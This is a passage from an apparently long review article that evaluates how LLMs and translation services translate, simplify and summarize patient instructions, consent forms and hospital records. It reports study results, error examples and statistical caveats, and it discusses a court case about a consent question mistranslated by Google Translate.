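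The exception was return precautions, the signs that should bring a patient back to the hospital. The median score was 1 out of 4 without a translation and 2 with one (p = 0.009). This is encouraging because patients must have return precautions in writing. But the finding is fragile, because the researchers did not assign patients to the groups at random and lost about a third of them before the interview. The result also misses the threshold of about 0.007 that a strict correction for testing seven topics would require. A median of 2 is still poor. Many patients who had the translation could not explain well when to come back, so an accurate translation evidently doesn't guarantee that the reader understands or remembers it.

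### Why the studies disagree about Chinese

The noninferiority study and the Seattle study reached opposite results for Chinese. In the noninferiority study, Google Translate and ChatGPT-4o were both noninferior to the professionals on all four scales, including fluency, where both had fallen short in Spanish. In the Seattle study, Azure's Chinese translations were inferior on all four scales, and half of the sections contained a clinically impactful error.

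The margin, 0.5 points in one study and 0.2 in the other, is an obvious possible explanation. The wider margin is lenient. If one translation in eight fell from a severity score of 5 (no effect on care) to 1 (dangerous) and the rest stayed the same, the average would drop by 0.5. With a margin of 0.2, only one translation in twenty could fall that far.

The margin does not explain the disagreement, however, as one can see by applying the wider margin to Seattle's published intervals.

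| Scale | Spanish: difference (95% interval) | Passes at 0.5? | Chinese: difference (95% interval) | Passes at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.38 (0.23 to 0.53) | No | 0.89 (0.72 to 1.06) | No |
| Adequacy | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.19) | Yes | 0.49 (0.34 to 0.64) | No |
| Meaning | 0.08 (−0.04 to 0.20) | Yes | 0.95 (0.77 to 1.14) | No |
| Severity | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.14) | Yes | 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12) | No |

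With a margin of 0.5, the Seattle study's Spanish translations pass on three scales and fail on fluency, as they do in the 2026 study. The Chinese translations still fail on every scale, so the cause must lie in the systems, the texts or the people.

The two studies tested different systems, and Azure may be weaker in Chinese than Google Translate and ChatGPT-4o. Kong and colleagues' good Chinese results with Google Translate and ChatGPT-4 support this explanation. The Seattle study also used pediatric templates, while the 2026 study used individually written emergency instructions. Finally, Seattle's raters scored 30 to 80 words at a time and the 2026 raters scored whole instructions of 100 to 500 words, where a single error may lower the score less.

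The human benchmark is another possible explanation, since the Seattle study compared the machine with a company's translators and the 2026 study used medical interpreters. Wu and colleagues point out that interpreters are trained for speech and that translating documents is a separate profession. If the interpreters' written Chinese was only moderately good, their translations would have been easier for the machines to match.

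A third study makes it harder to attribute everything to the system. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) tested the November 2024 version of ChatGPT-4o on 20 free-text instructions from a children's hospital. The 42 raters were linguists, clinicians and family caregivers, with six to eight for each of six languages. Raters generally scored ChatGPT-4o's Chinese translations lower than the professional ones. Asked to choose among these two versions and a third, in which a linguist had corrected ChatGPT-4o's draft, they preferred the uncorrected Chinese only 13.6% of the time.

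Both this result and that of the 2026 study, which tested a model of the same name, could be correct despite the apparent contradiction. Brewster and colleagues tested whether the difference from the professionals was greater than zero, while the 2026 study tested whether it was smaller than 0.5. A shortfall of 0.3 points would count as significantly worse in the first study and as noninferior in the second.

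Raters also add considerable noise. Brewster and colleagues report only moderate agreement for five of their six languages, with intraclass correlations from 0.50 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026) provides a more extreme example from a different kind of text. Eight radiologists in Heidelberg each scored DeepL's English translations of the same 30 German radiology reports. Their agreement on a five-point quality scale was close to chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

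Yet when the same radiologists corrected the translations, the corrected versions closely resembled each other, partly because everyone started from the same draft and left most of it unchanged. But Seibold and colleagues also found that readers often corrected the same error even when they disagreed about how bad the translation was. Counting specific errors is probably a better way to compare systems than averaging scores, and local tests should ask raters to mark errors as well as score the text.

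### Languages beyond Spanish and Chinese

Google Translate's accuracy already differed between languages in 2019, when Elaine Khoong and colleagues had translators rate its versions of emergency instructions. Taira and colleagues report that 8% of the Spanish translations were inaccurate and 2% were potentially harmful, compared with 19% and 8% of the Chinese translations. In Taira's own study, volunteers judged translations of 20 common phrases in 2019 and early 2020. They found that Google Translate kept the meaning 94% of the time in Spanish, 77.5% in Vietnamese, 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian.

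LLMs had not removed the gap by 2024. In Brewster and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-4o did worst in Armenian and Somali. Its Armenian translations averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for the professionals', and raters preferred them to the other two versions only 5% of the time. An earlier study by the same lead researcher covered 20 standardized pediatric instructions. According to Medical Xpress' *Machine translations similar to professionals for Spanish, Portuguese discharge instructions* (2024), Google Translate and ChatGPT-4 were comparable to professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but fell well short in Haitian Creole, where 33.3% of ChatGPT's translations contained a clinically significant error, compared with 23.3% of Google's and 8.3% of the professionals'.

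The usual explanation, that these languages have little text on the web for a system to learn from, is broadly right but does not predict every case. Researchers usually count Bengali among the underrepresented languages, yet ChatGPT-4o's Bengali translations scored 3.6 for overall quality and the professionals' scored 3.5. Chinese and Arabic have far more text online, but ChatGPT-4o's translations into them compared less well with the professionals'. Russian is also well represented, but it lagged behind Spanish and Chinese in Kong and colleagues' study. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, reports that in that study about 89% of the Russian sentences were accurate for GPT-4 and about 80% for Google Translate. Anyone who wants to use a system in a particular language will have to test it in that language.

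In a small test, Wu and colleagues used the September 2024 public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate to translate four short emergency instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. One professional translator per language judged the results. Copilot and Google Translate each produced two potentially harmful translations into Albanian and one into Portuguese. ChatGPT-4 produced none, and its Albanian translations scored 3.75 out of 5, compared with 3.19 for Google Translate.

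That makes zero harmful translations out of 12 for ChatGPT-4. A system that produced a harmful translation one time in five would still produce none in 12 about 7% of the time. The study supports choosing ChatGPT-4 over Google Translate for Albanian, but it does not show that ChatGPT-4's Albanian translations were safe.

The same study seems to contradict the Seattle study on Vietnamese, since none of the three tools produced a harmful Vietnamese version. However, the two studies defined harm differently. Wu and colleagues counted a version as harmful if the translator thought it endangered the patient, while the Seattle study's figure of 41% includes errors that would only delay care. Wu and colleagues also used emergency instructions written for the study, at a sixth- to ninth-grade reading level and only five to seven sentences long.

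### Amharic and Tigrinya

The worst results after Somali come from two languages of Ethiopia and Eritrea. Nigatu and colleagues evaluated Google Translate's translations of 500 English sentences into each language, half from World Health Organization web pages and half from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries. Native speakers judged each translation, and a physician who speaks both languages checked their labels.

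Across the two languages, 46.6% of the discharge sentences and 38.5% of the public health sentences were translated inadequately. The discharge errors were also more dangerous. More than 17% of them carried a high clinical risk in each language, and in Amharic 7.75% were life-threatening, whereas the public health text contained a single life-threatening error. "Immobilize the person completely" became "move the person completely", a plan to "wean down this medication" became an aim to cut off breasts, and a gauze dressing became a gasoline cloth.

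These percentages are probably higher than Google Translate's error rate in ordinary use. The team wanted a varied collection of errors, so it deliberately included many sentences that had changed a great deal when Google translated them into the target language and back. It also considered the number of medical terms, because these had gone wrong most often in a first trial. The comparison between the two kinds of text is more informative, because the team chose both in the same way. It suggests that how well a system translates public health leaflets is a poor guide to how well it will translate a discharge summary.

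To improve translation into the two weaker languages, the researchers translated from English into Arabic and then from Arabic into the target language. They chose Arabic because it is related to both languages and because only 6% of Google's Arabic output had been inadequate in a small trial. This helped with some ambiguous words. Direct translation had turned a disease that "has been progressing over the week" into one that was improving, and going through Arabic corrected the error. In Tigrinya, the share of discharge sentences with a high-risk error fell by 6.8 percentage points.

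The detour did not help when the system lacked the right word. With or without it, the system translated "antibiotics" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya. The researchers also warn that removing ambiguity can leave an instruction clear but wrong, which is a risk with any partial remedy. A patient is more likely to act on a clear instruction to take insecticide than on a garbled one.

### Newer models

All the LLMs in these studies of instructions date from 2023 or 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since. The conventional services are harder to date because Microsoft and Google update them without publishing version numbers. The Azure results cannot be older than the instructions, the last of which the hospital issued in May 2024. None of these figures measures how well the best system available in December 2026 would translate a hospital's instructions.

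The newest LLMs tested on medical translation in a large study are from 2025. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on 22 documents, half of them vaccine information sheets and half cancer leaflets. Each model translated the documents into eight languages, then translated its own output back into English. Software called LaBSE scored how close in meaning the result was to the original, with 1 being a perfect match.

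Average scores ranged from 0.92 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.99 for Claude Opus 4.5. Tagalog and Haitian Creole together scored 0.952, and the four most widely represented languages scored 0.948, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the 2025 models may have closed much of the gap that earlier studies found for Haitian Creole.

That may be true, but these scores can't establish it. No human rated the translations, and Anyaegbuna and colleagues warn that the software may miss an invented dose or a "do not take" that has become "take". The scores may also favor literal translations, whether or not they are best for a patient. The professional translations scored only 0.92 to 0.94 when the models translated them back into English, below Claude's own translations. This is more likely because a literal translation returns more easily to its original wording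 than because Claude translates better than the professionals do.

In the same study, the results were less favorable when software compared the models' translations directly with the professional ones. Tagalog and Haitian Creole scored lower than the widely represented languages (0.837 against 0.879 on COMET). The models may have worded things differently without changing the meaning, or they may have made more mistakes. In Tagalog they also left 68% of the English medical terms in English. Medical Tagalog often keeps English terms, but a similarity score can't show whether a particular patient knows them.

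The documents were easier to translate than discharge instructions because professional editors had written them for the public. The models may also have been trained on them, since both the English texts and their translations are on the web. To test for this, the team shuffled the sentences and ran the translations again. Scores did not change significantly in 83% of the combinations of model and language, but Claude's Tagalog score fell by 6%, which could be a sign that it had memorized part of the material. Two of Kimi K2's translations were missing, apparently because a content filter had blocked them.

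In January 2026, Seibold and colleagues used DeepL to translate reports that doctors write for other doctors. Radiologists rated 65% of the translations good or excellent and 11% poor or unusable. One mistake turned *Mehrsklerosierung*, a hardening of bone, into "multiple sclerosis". Evidently, a fluent translation can name the wrong disease even from German to English, which is among the best-supported language pairs.

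As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have had human raters judge patient instructions translated by an LLM released that year. The newest models probably make fewer errors than those of 2024, especially in languages that the older models translated poorly. Nobody has measured how many fewer, or whether the remaining errors are harmless.

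## Simplifying patient instructions and consent forms

Simplifying a text, unlike translating it, requires leaving things out. A hospital discharge summary, for instance, is mainly a letter to the patient's next doctor. It mixes the doses and appointments that the patient needs to know about with test results that they can do without. An LLM that turns it into a patient version has to tell these apart, often with little more guidance than a request for plain language.

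### How easier reading leads to loss

Researchers usually measure simplicity with a readability formula. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, one of the most widely used, estimates the US school grade a reader needs from two averages:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A rewrite can lower its grade only by shortening sentences or using words with fewer syllables. The invented medicine sheet ended with "If you pass black stools, go to the emergency department." That sentence has 10 words and 15 syllables, which puts it at grade 6.0. "See your doctor if you feel bad" is at grade 0.6, but it leaves out the warning sign and the urgency. The formula gives "Do not drive" and "You can drive" the same grade.

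Asking an LLM for text that a 12-year-old can read leads to shorter sentences and more common words, just as writing to a readability formula does, although the LLM doesn't normally calculate the formula. Shortening sentences can remove conditions and exceptions, which are often in subordinate clauses. "Liver failure is uncommon, but the risk is higher if you have cirrhosis" might become "Liver failure is uncommon", which would mislead a patient who has cirrhosis. Common words also tend to have wider meanings than technical ones.

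A simplified text can be longer than the original and still omit critical details, so length is a poor guide to whether it is complete. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o simplify 20 German summaries for heart patients. The median length rose from 287 words to about 380 when the team entered each summary whole, and to 866 when it entered the sections one at a time. Some of the versions made from whole summaries left out the doses of medicines.

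### Replacing technical terms

Physicians who rated the German summaries commented on errors, several of which involved a single term. Other examples come from *Large language models and artificial intelligence* (Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of AI-written letters from outpatient clinics.

| Source text | Rewrite | Problem | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial flutter | A different heartbeat | Much wider meaning | Rust and colleagues |
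| Stump | Remaining part of your hand | Narrower meaning | Nigatu and colleagues |
| Hypoglycemia | High blood sugar | Mistaken definition | Invented |
| Two vessels were blocked | Two vessels are blocked | Past problem presented as current | Rust and colleagues |
| A cast, with no removal date | A date for removing the cast | Added background | Sheldon and colleagues |
| Patent foramen ovale | A small hole in your heart | Correct but alarming | Rust and colleagues |

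Atrial flutter is a fast rhythm in the heart's upper chambers that can lead to a stroke, so many people who have it take a blood thinner. Replacing the term with "a different heartbeat" gives them no reason to think that a missed dose matters. A useful replacement must explain what the condition is and why it needs treatment, which takes more words than the original term. One of the physicians similarly doubted that a patient without background knowledge would understand a mere translation of the jargon.

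A mistaken definition can be worse than the jargon it replaces. A patient who doesn't know the word "hypoglycemia" may ask someone what it means, but one who reads that it means high blood sugar may take insulin when they need sugar.

The error about the blocked vessels may have arisen partly because the physicians who supplied the summaries had removed the dates to protect patients' privacy. Rust and colleagues suspect that the missing dates caused the model to confuse past and present conditions. Any hospital that removes dates before sending text to an outside LLM runs the same risk.

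The last row of the table concerns a patent foramen ovale, a small opening between the heart's upper chambers that never closed after birth and is usually harmless. The plain wording is accurate, so this isn't semantic drift in the strict sense, but a patient could easily take it for bad news. The physicians flagged insensitive wording and inaccurate information seven times each.

### Discharge summaries

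Two studies from 2024 gave the first widely quoted error rates. In one, Zaretsky and colleagues had an LLM rewrite 50 discharge summaries for patients. The rewrites lowered the reading level from 11th grade to 6th, according to NYU Langone, the New York health system where the team worked. Two physicians reviewed each rewrite, and 18 of the 100 reviews raised a safety concern, mostly about something the model had left out. The physicians gave 54% of the rewrites the top rating for accuracy and judged 56% to be complete.

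The other study, *The quality and safety of using generative AI* by Stanceski, Zhong and colleagues, gave 100 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital to GPT-3.5. Clinicians found potentially harmful issues caused by the model in 18 of the 100 results and less serious ones in 28. This 18 is not directly comparable with Zaretsky's figure of 18, because Stanceski's team counted documents after the clinicians had settled their disagreements, while Zaretsky's counted individual reviews, two for each document.

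One of the harmful errors concerned carbamazepine, a drug for epilepsy. The dose was one 400 mg tablet twice a day in the source but two tablets twice a day in the rewrite. That doubles the daily dose from 800 mg to 1,600 mg, although the drug, tablet strength and frequency are all correct.

GPT-3.5 handled medicines much better than follow-up actions such as appointments and tests:

| Result | Medicines | Follow-up actions |
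|---|---|---|
| Rewrites that included every item | 90% | 50% |
| Rewrites that added an item | 3% | 42% |

Summaries usually list medicines together, while follow-up actions may be scattered through the text, which probably explains part of the gap. The clinicians also agreed only moderately on whether a rewrite included every action (a kappa of 0.52, against 0.89 for medicines), so the 50% is a rougher figure than the 90%.

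The rewrites were much shorter than the originals, with a median of 267 words against 1,506. They were hardly easier to read, as the average reading grade level fell only from 10.7 to 10.1. Half of the patients would have received instructions that left out at least one thing they were supposed to do.

Entering the text one section at a time may make the simplified version more complete. When Rust and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, physicians agreed that the result was complete in 92% of ratings, compared with 78% when the model received the whole summary. Doses were missing only from the whole-summary versions. However, the difference in completeness narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.055), and physicians agreed slightly less often that the section-by-section text was correct (80%, compared with 85%). The study used only 20 summaries, so the method is promising but unproven.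 It also produced text three times as long as the original, which some patients may not finish.

These studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates are out of date. The same kinds of error will probably persist in later models, because simplifying a text still requires judging which details a patient doesn't need.

### Clinic letters

In the United Kingdom, specialists write to a patient's general practitioner after an outpatient visit. Official guidance now asks them to address the letter to the patient instead, but few do so in language that most patients can read. Sheldon and colleagues searched for studies, up to November 2025, of AI that writes or simplifies such letters, and found seven. The AI versions kept between 10% and 100% of the information.

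That range is less informative than it looks because it mixes different tasks. The 10% figure comes from a study in which GPT-3.5 wrote letters about invented skin cancer cases. Only two of the seven studies simplified real letters, and both reported that the AI version kept all the clinical information.

In a study by Stoneham and colleagues, GPT-3.5 rewrote 70 letters from hand clinics. The letters became harder to read, with their reading level rising from grade 9.2 to grade 11.3. Keeping every detail is easier when the text doesn't get simpler, so the study is weak evidence that simplification is safe. The two people who checked the content also had no structured method, though they noticed that the model had added emotional remarks.

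The other study is more encouraging. Cork and Hopcroft had GPT-4 simplify 23 consultants' letters from eight specialties. Clinicians found no missing or invented information. Fifteen patient representatives rated their understanding of the diagnosis at 4.41 out of 5 for the AI version and 2.61 for the original, and all of them preferred the AI version. Yet only one of the readability formulas showed a significant change, lowering the reading age from 17 to 16. Formulas evidently miss much of what helps or harms a reader. However, the study relied on the representatives' ratings of their own understanding and did not test it.

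In a study of consent letters for cosmetic surgery by Roberts and colleagues, ChatGPT described every complication as "rare", including wound infection, which occurs in 16% of breast reductions. On a European scale for describing side effects, that frequency is "very common". A complete list of complications can therefore still mislead patients about the risk.

Human-written letters are also an imperfect standard. In four scripted dermatology consultations, letters that doctors dictated contained 58.8% of the relevant information, compared with 92.6% for ChatGPT-4o's letters. Sheldon and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for every main outcome, and none of the seven studies examined whether the errors could harm patients.

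### Whether patients understand more

The best evidence for simplification comes from a study that tested readers' comprehension. In *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT4-Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) took four discharge summaries, for pneumonia, heart failure, stroke and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asked GPT-4 for "a detailed summary" of each, suited to a patient with low health literacy. Each participant read two original summaries and two simplified ones, assigned at random. After each summary, they answered four multiple-choice questions about why the patient was in the hospital, what happened there, which medicines the patient should take and why the patient needed a follow-up visit.

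| Measure | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 4 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 16 | 12.6 | 14.9 |
| Reading time | 324 seconds | 158 seconds |

Participants understood more in half the time. The gains were larger among people who said they knew little about health. Black participants scored 0.63 points lower than White participants on the original summaries, after adjustment for other differences in health literacy, but only 0.22 points lower on the simplified ones.

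Only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Those who dropped out were disproportionately Black and without a bachelor's degree. Because participants read both kinds of text, this doesn't weaken the basic comparison much, but it makes the results less certain for the groups with the most to gain. Participants also read about strangers, whereas someone reading about their own stroke may be more motivated, or too upset to concentrate.

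Kumar and colleagues had also picked the prompt that gave the most readable and comprehensive results, and they used one simplified version per summary. A hospital that generates thousands of versions automatically can't choose the best ones. Four questions also can't reveal everything a rewrite left out, so a reader could answer them all correctly even if the text had lost the instruction to stop taking a medicine. The result shows how much patients can gain when a rewrite is good, but the error studies show how often rewrites aren't good enough.

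### The Korean consent forms

Consent forms raise a further problem because patients base a decision on them. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (2025), Oh, Kim and colleagues collected the forms that seven South Korean hospitals use for liver resection, the removal of part of the liver. They asked ChatGPT-4o to rewrite each one for a first-year middle school student while keeping all essential information.

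The forms became much easier to read. The average sentence shrank from about 14 words to 9, the share of difficult words fell from 77% to 49%, and both Korean readability scores improved significantly. The forms also lost a quarter of their words on average, but the longest shrank by half and one of the shortest by only 8%, so the simplified versions ended up at similar lengths. The model may have tended toward a typical length for such a text, whatever the original contained.

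Seven liver surgeons then rated the forms, with at least two surgeons per form, without being told which version they were reading. The highest rating any form received was 3. These are the average ratings for the description of risks:

| Hospital | Original | Simplified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.50 | 1.85 | −0.65 |
| B | 2.15 | 1.85 | −0.30 |
| C | 2.85 | 2.50 | −0.35 |
| D | 2.85 | 1.80 | −1.05 |
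| E | 1.70 | 1.50 | −0.20 |
| F | 2.15 | 1.80 | −0.35 |
| G | 1.85 | 2.15 | +0.30 |

The average fell by 0.371. A paired t test on the seven before-and-after averages was not significant (P = .06). The averages in the table imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.75 to a rise of about 0.01.

The researchers also fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which takes into account that some surgeons are stricter than others and some hospitals' forms are better than others:

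rating = β₀ + β₁ × edited + hospital effect + surgeon effect + error

Here "edited" is 1 for a simplified form and 0 for an original, so β₁ is the average effect of simplification. The estimate was again −0.371, but in this model it was significant (P = .01). The surgeons' overall impression also fell significantly in the model, by 0.5 (P = .03), but not in the paired test (P = .13). Ratings for benefits and alternatives did not change significantly in either analysis.

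The loss in the risk descriptions is probably real, since six of the seven forms got worse. But mixed-effects models can understate uncertainty with so few hospitals, and the team tested four outcomes and did not mention correcting for multiple comparisons. The result for overall impression would not be statistically significant after such a correction.

Hospital G's form improved on all four ratings. Its original was among the weakest, so simplification may help poor forms and harm good ones. But chance would produce a similar pattern, because an unusually low first rating tends to be followed by a higher one.

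Oh and colleagues examined the form whose risk rating fell the most to see what it had lost. The list of possible complications was largely intact, but the entries for serious ones, such as liver failure and ascites (fluid in the abdomen), often lacked details of how doctors would manage them and when they were more likely or more severe. A checker who compared only the names of the complications would have missed these omissions. The lower rating may also partly reflect style, since the surgeons found the simplified text less professional.

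The prompt had instructed the model to keep all essential information without defining "essential". In *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) suggest a more specific instruction: use only the approved leaflet, keep every risk, alternative, number and time period, and refer the patient to the surgical team where information is missing. They offer it as an unvalidated example. It would have only partly addressed the Korean problem, because "more likely if you have cirrhosis" contains no number.

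### Consent forms with better results

Three other studies reported more favorable results, but each measured something other than whether a rewrite kept the meaning of its source.

In *Optimization of University Counseling Consent Forms With Large Language Models*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Grok-4 rewrite 33 Chinese consent forms for student counseling. Five experts scored the forms against a list of 20 topics, such as confidentiality, fees and crisis procedures. The average score rose from 45 out of 100 for the originals to 53 for GPT-5's rewrites and 55 for Grok-4's. Ten student volunteers also found the rewrites clearer, but like Cork and Hopcroft's patient representatives, they rated their own understanding and were not tested on it.

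The prompt instructed the models to add missing information as well as preserve what was there, and most of the gain came from more specific content. Grok-4's forms were 40% longer than the originals. But the models had no access to the universities' own procedures, and the scoring did not test whether the added details were true. If a form left out how long the counseling center keeps its records and a model added "three years", the form would earn points for being specific even if the center kept them for ten. The experts' scores for steps that a student could act on barely rose, probably because those steps depend on local facts, such as whom to call in a crisis.

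*Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models* (Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the open-weight model Mistral 8x22B could write the opening summary of consent forms for four research studies from their protocols. Eight evaluators found the model's summaries about as accurate and complete as the human-written ones and easier to understand (91% against 67% on a checklist). The model's descriptions of risks scored 2.63 out of 3 and the human-written ones 2.38, a difference that was not statistically significant.

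The evaluators were coauthors of the paper, and the team had used the same checklist to write the model's prompts. This helps explain why the model scored 100% for "actionability" and the humans scored 0%. The score depends on one item, whether the text tells readers how to give consent. None of the four studies tested a drug or an operation, so their risks were probably simpler to describe than those of liver surgery.

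The most recent and most careful comparison, *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026), used the records of 70 patients at a Beijing hospital who were starting targeted drugs for rheumatic diseases. DeepSeek-V4-pro drafted consent text for each patient from the record. Three rheumatologists rated the draft and the text written by the patient's physician, without knowing which was which. Two other physicians checked every clinical statement against the record.

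| Result | DeepSeek | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Median overall quality score | 60 | 50 |
| Median score for alternatives | 5 | 1 |
| Texts with an unsupported statement | 27.1% | 0% |
| Texts with an omission | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| Texts with another inaccuracy | 10.0% | 7.1% |

The model covered risks, benefits and alternatives more fully. The physicians' forms barely discussed alternatives, which is a serious fault in a consent form. But more than a quarter of the model's texts contained a statement about the patient that the record did not support. Typically, the model presented a medically plausible inference as fact. In a hypothetical case, if the record listed long-term steroid treatment, the model might write that the patient has osteoporosis. The differences in omissions and other inaccuracies were not significant.

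The rheumatologists had the records in front of them, but their ratings for faithfulness to the record did not differ significantly between the two sets of texts. The other physicians found the unsupported statements by checking each statement in the texts. This discrepancy is a reason to distrust the favorable ratings in the other studies too.

The model's texts covered more than the physicians' but were harder to read (7.87 against 7.10 on a scale with a maximum of 8). They were new drafts rather than simplifications, so the 27% doesn't measure how often a model adds false statements when it rewrites an existing form.

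### Is a detail worth keeping if patients don't understand it?

The Korean surgeons gave the simplified forms lower ratings for losing details. Many patients might never have taken in those details, so one could argue that the loss didn't matter.

Stanceski and colleagues cite a study of 254 older Americans in which 22% did not understand how to take their medicines after leaving the hospital, including 48% of those with low health literacy. Difficult consent forms also seem to make people more likely to drop out of research studies. Luo and colleagues cite an analysis of American trials that linked each additional grade level in the form's reading difficulty to about 16% more dropout. Every minor detail in a form also draws attention away from the major ones.

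A faithful text does not guarantee understanding either, as the pilot study of Claude's Spanish translations suggested. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* describes a randomized comparison of machine and professional translations of a booklet about treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer. Participants had to identify the main goal of the treatment and answer a true-or-false question about whether the medicines could cure the disease completely. Only 10 of the 61 people who read the machine translation and 9 of the 60 who read the professional one got both right. On the true-or-false question alone, fewer than half in each group answered correctly, which is about what guessing would produce.

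One reason to keep details is that a relative, pharmacist or emergency doctor may rely on the same sheet as the patient. Keeping a difficult word also lets patients ask what it means, which they can't do if it has been removed. In Korea, according to Oh and colleagues, doctors have a legal duty to explain risks and alternatives in sufficient detail, and an oversimplified form could fail to meet it.

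A writer can often explain a difficult detail instead of cutting it or leaving it hard to read, an option both sides overlook. "Electrolyte imbalance" can become "changes in the salts in your blood, which can affect your heartbeat". Explanations take more words, so the writer still has to choose which details to include. A sensible test is whether the detail could change what the reader does or agrees to. A dose passes that test even if the patient finds it confusing, and so does a much higher risk of liver failure for people with cirrhosis. The name of the drug that doctors would use to treat ascites probably doesn't.

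Another option is to produce two documents, a full one for the record and the next doctor and a plain one for the patient. In an earlier study that Sheldon and colleagues describe, clinicians dictated both kinds of letter for each of 84 patients, and the letters written for patients were easier to read and contained fewer terms that patients didn't understand. No study has tested pairs of letters in which AI writes the patient's version. Someone would also have to check that the two documents agree.

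Conversation may improve patients' understanding more than rewriting the text does. Koliou and colleagues report that 11 of 13 interactive digital tools improved patients' comprehension, as did all three approaches in which a clinician asked patients questions or had them explain the information back. None of the AI consent studies they reviewed showed that patients understood more.

### Consent through a mistranslated question

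Consent can depend on one short sentence. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had to decide whether a driver had agreed to a car search that a state trooper requested through Google Translate.

The trooper had stopped the car at about 3 a.m. in September 2017 because its registration was suspended. The driver spoke very little English and the trooper spoke no Spanish, so the trooper typed questions into a laptop and the driver read the translations on the screen. The trooper testified that he typed "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car" and pointed to his eyes and then to the car. The driver said "yeah, yeah, go". The trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

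Google Translate rendered the question as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" *Buscar* means "to look for", and a Spanish speaker would more naturally use *registrar* or *revisar* for searching a car. When the court's witnesses put the Spanish back into Google Translate, it returned "Can I find the car?" A professional interpreter testified that the translation was literally correct but was not the question the trooper meant to ask. The driver, who was sitting in the patrol car, had to guess what the trooper meant. The interpreter counted nine times during the stop when the driver said he didn't understand.

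Under American law, consent to a search has to be "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". The court found that the government hadn't shown this and excluded the drugs as evidence. Prosecutors argued that the trooper had relied on the translation in good faith, since someone who speaks no Spanish can't judge any translation, whether from a machine or a person. The court rejected that argument. It accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when the officer could have called a live interpreter.

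A year earlier, a federal court in Texas had reached the opposite result in a case with nearly the same wording. Grosdidier (2019) compares the two cases in *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way*. The Texas trooper also used *buscar*, but he first asked in English whether he could look or search, pointing as he did so, and the driver showed that he had understood by opening the trunk. The Kansas driver only said yes and then stood by the road as the trooper directed, and the court did not treat his obedience as consent.

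Neither ruling governs medical consent, and a current LLM told who was asking and why would probably choose a better verb. But patients also say yes to questions they have only partly understood, and signing a translated form is weaker evidence of understanding than opening a trunk. The Kansas court also couldn't establish which question the driver had answered, because the patrol car's camera had recorded his answers but nobody had kept the text on the laptop. A hospital can avoid this problem by filing the exact wording the patient saw together with the source text.

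## Summarizing and repeated rewriting

A simplified text can grow longer to keep every critical detail, but a summary has to be shorter than its source, so the person or system writing it must decide what matters. As in simplification, conditions, exceptions and negations are at risk of being dropped because the sentence stays grammatical without them. An exception also looks minor because it applies to few readers, though it may be the most important part of the page for them.

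### Summaries of hospital records

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a 2023 version of GPT-4 summarized the notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. The model cut a typical note from about 800 words to 235. Of the summaries, 33% were free of errors, 47% left out relevant information, and 42% contained something the note did not support, although the prompt had forbidden additions.

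One summary left out a concern that the patient had taken an overdose of Tylenol. Another reported a negative result as positive on an eye-movement exam used to look for signs of stroke in dizzy patients. GPT-4 also invented follow-up appointments in 11 cases. Some of the additions were caused by the study's design. Software had removed identifying details from the notes, and GPT-4 filled 15 of the resulting blanks with guesses. In one case, it attributed a patient's vertigo to a stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

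Unlike the study by Williams and colleagues, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), published in JAMA Internal Medicine, had human summaries for comparison. It covers 100 hospital stays of three to six days, each with one narrative by a physician and one by an LLM. Two reviewers from a group of 22 senior physicians assessed each narrative without knowing who or what had written it.

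| Average result | LLM | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Concision, out of 5 | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Comprehensiveness, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Errors per narrative | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm per error, 0 to 7 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm per narrative, 0 to 7 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The LLM's errors were no more dangerous on average than the physicians', but the LLM made 60% more errors. The potential for harm was low in both groups, and only one narrative, written by the LLM, scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. The reviewers didn't significantly prefer either kind of narrative, so a general impression of quality evidently doesn't reveal the extra errors.

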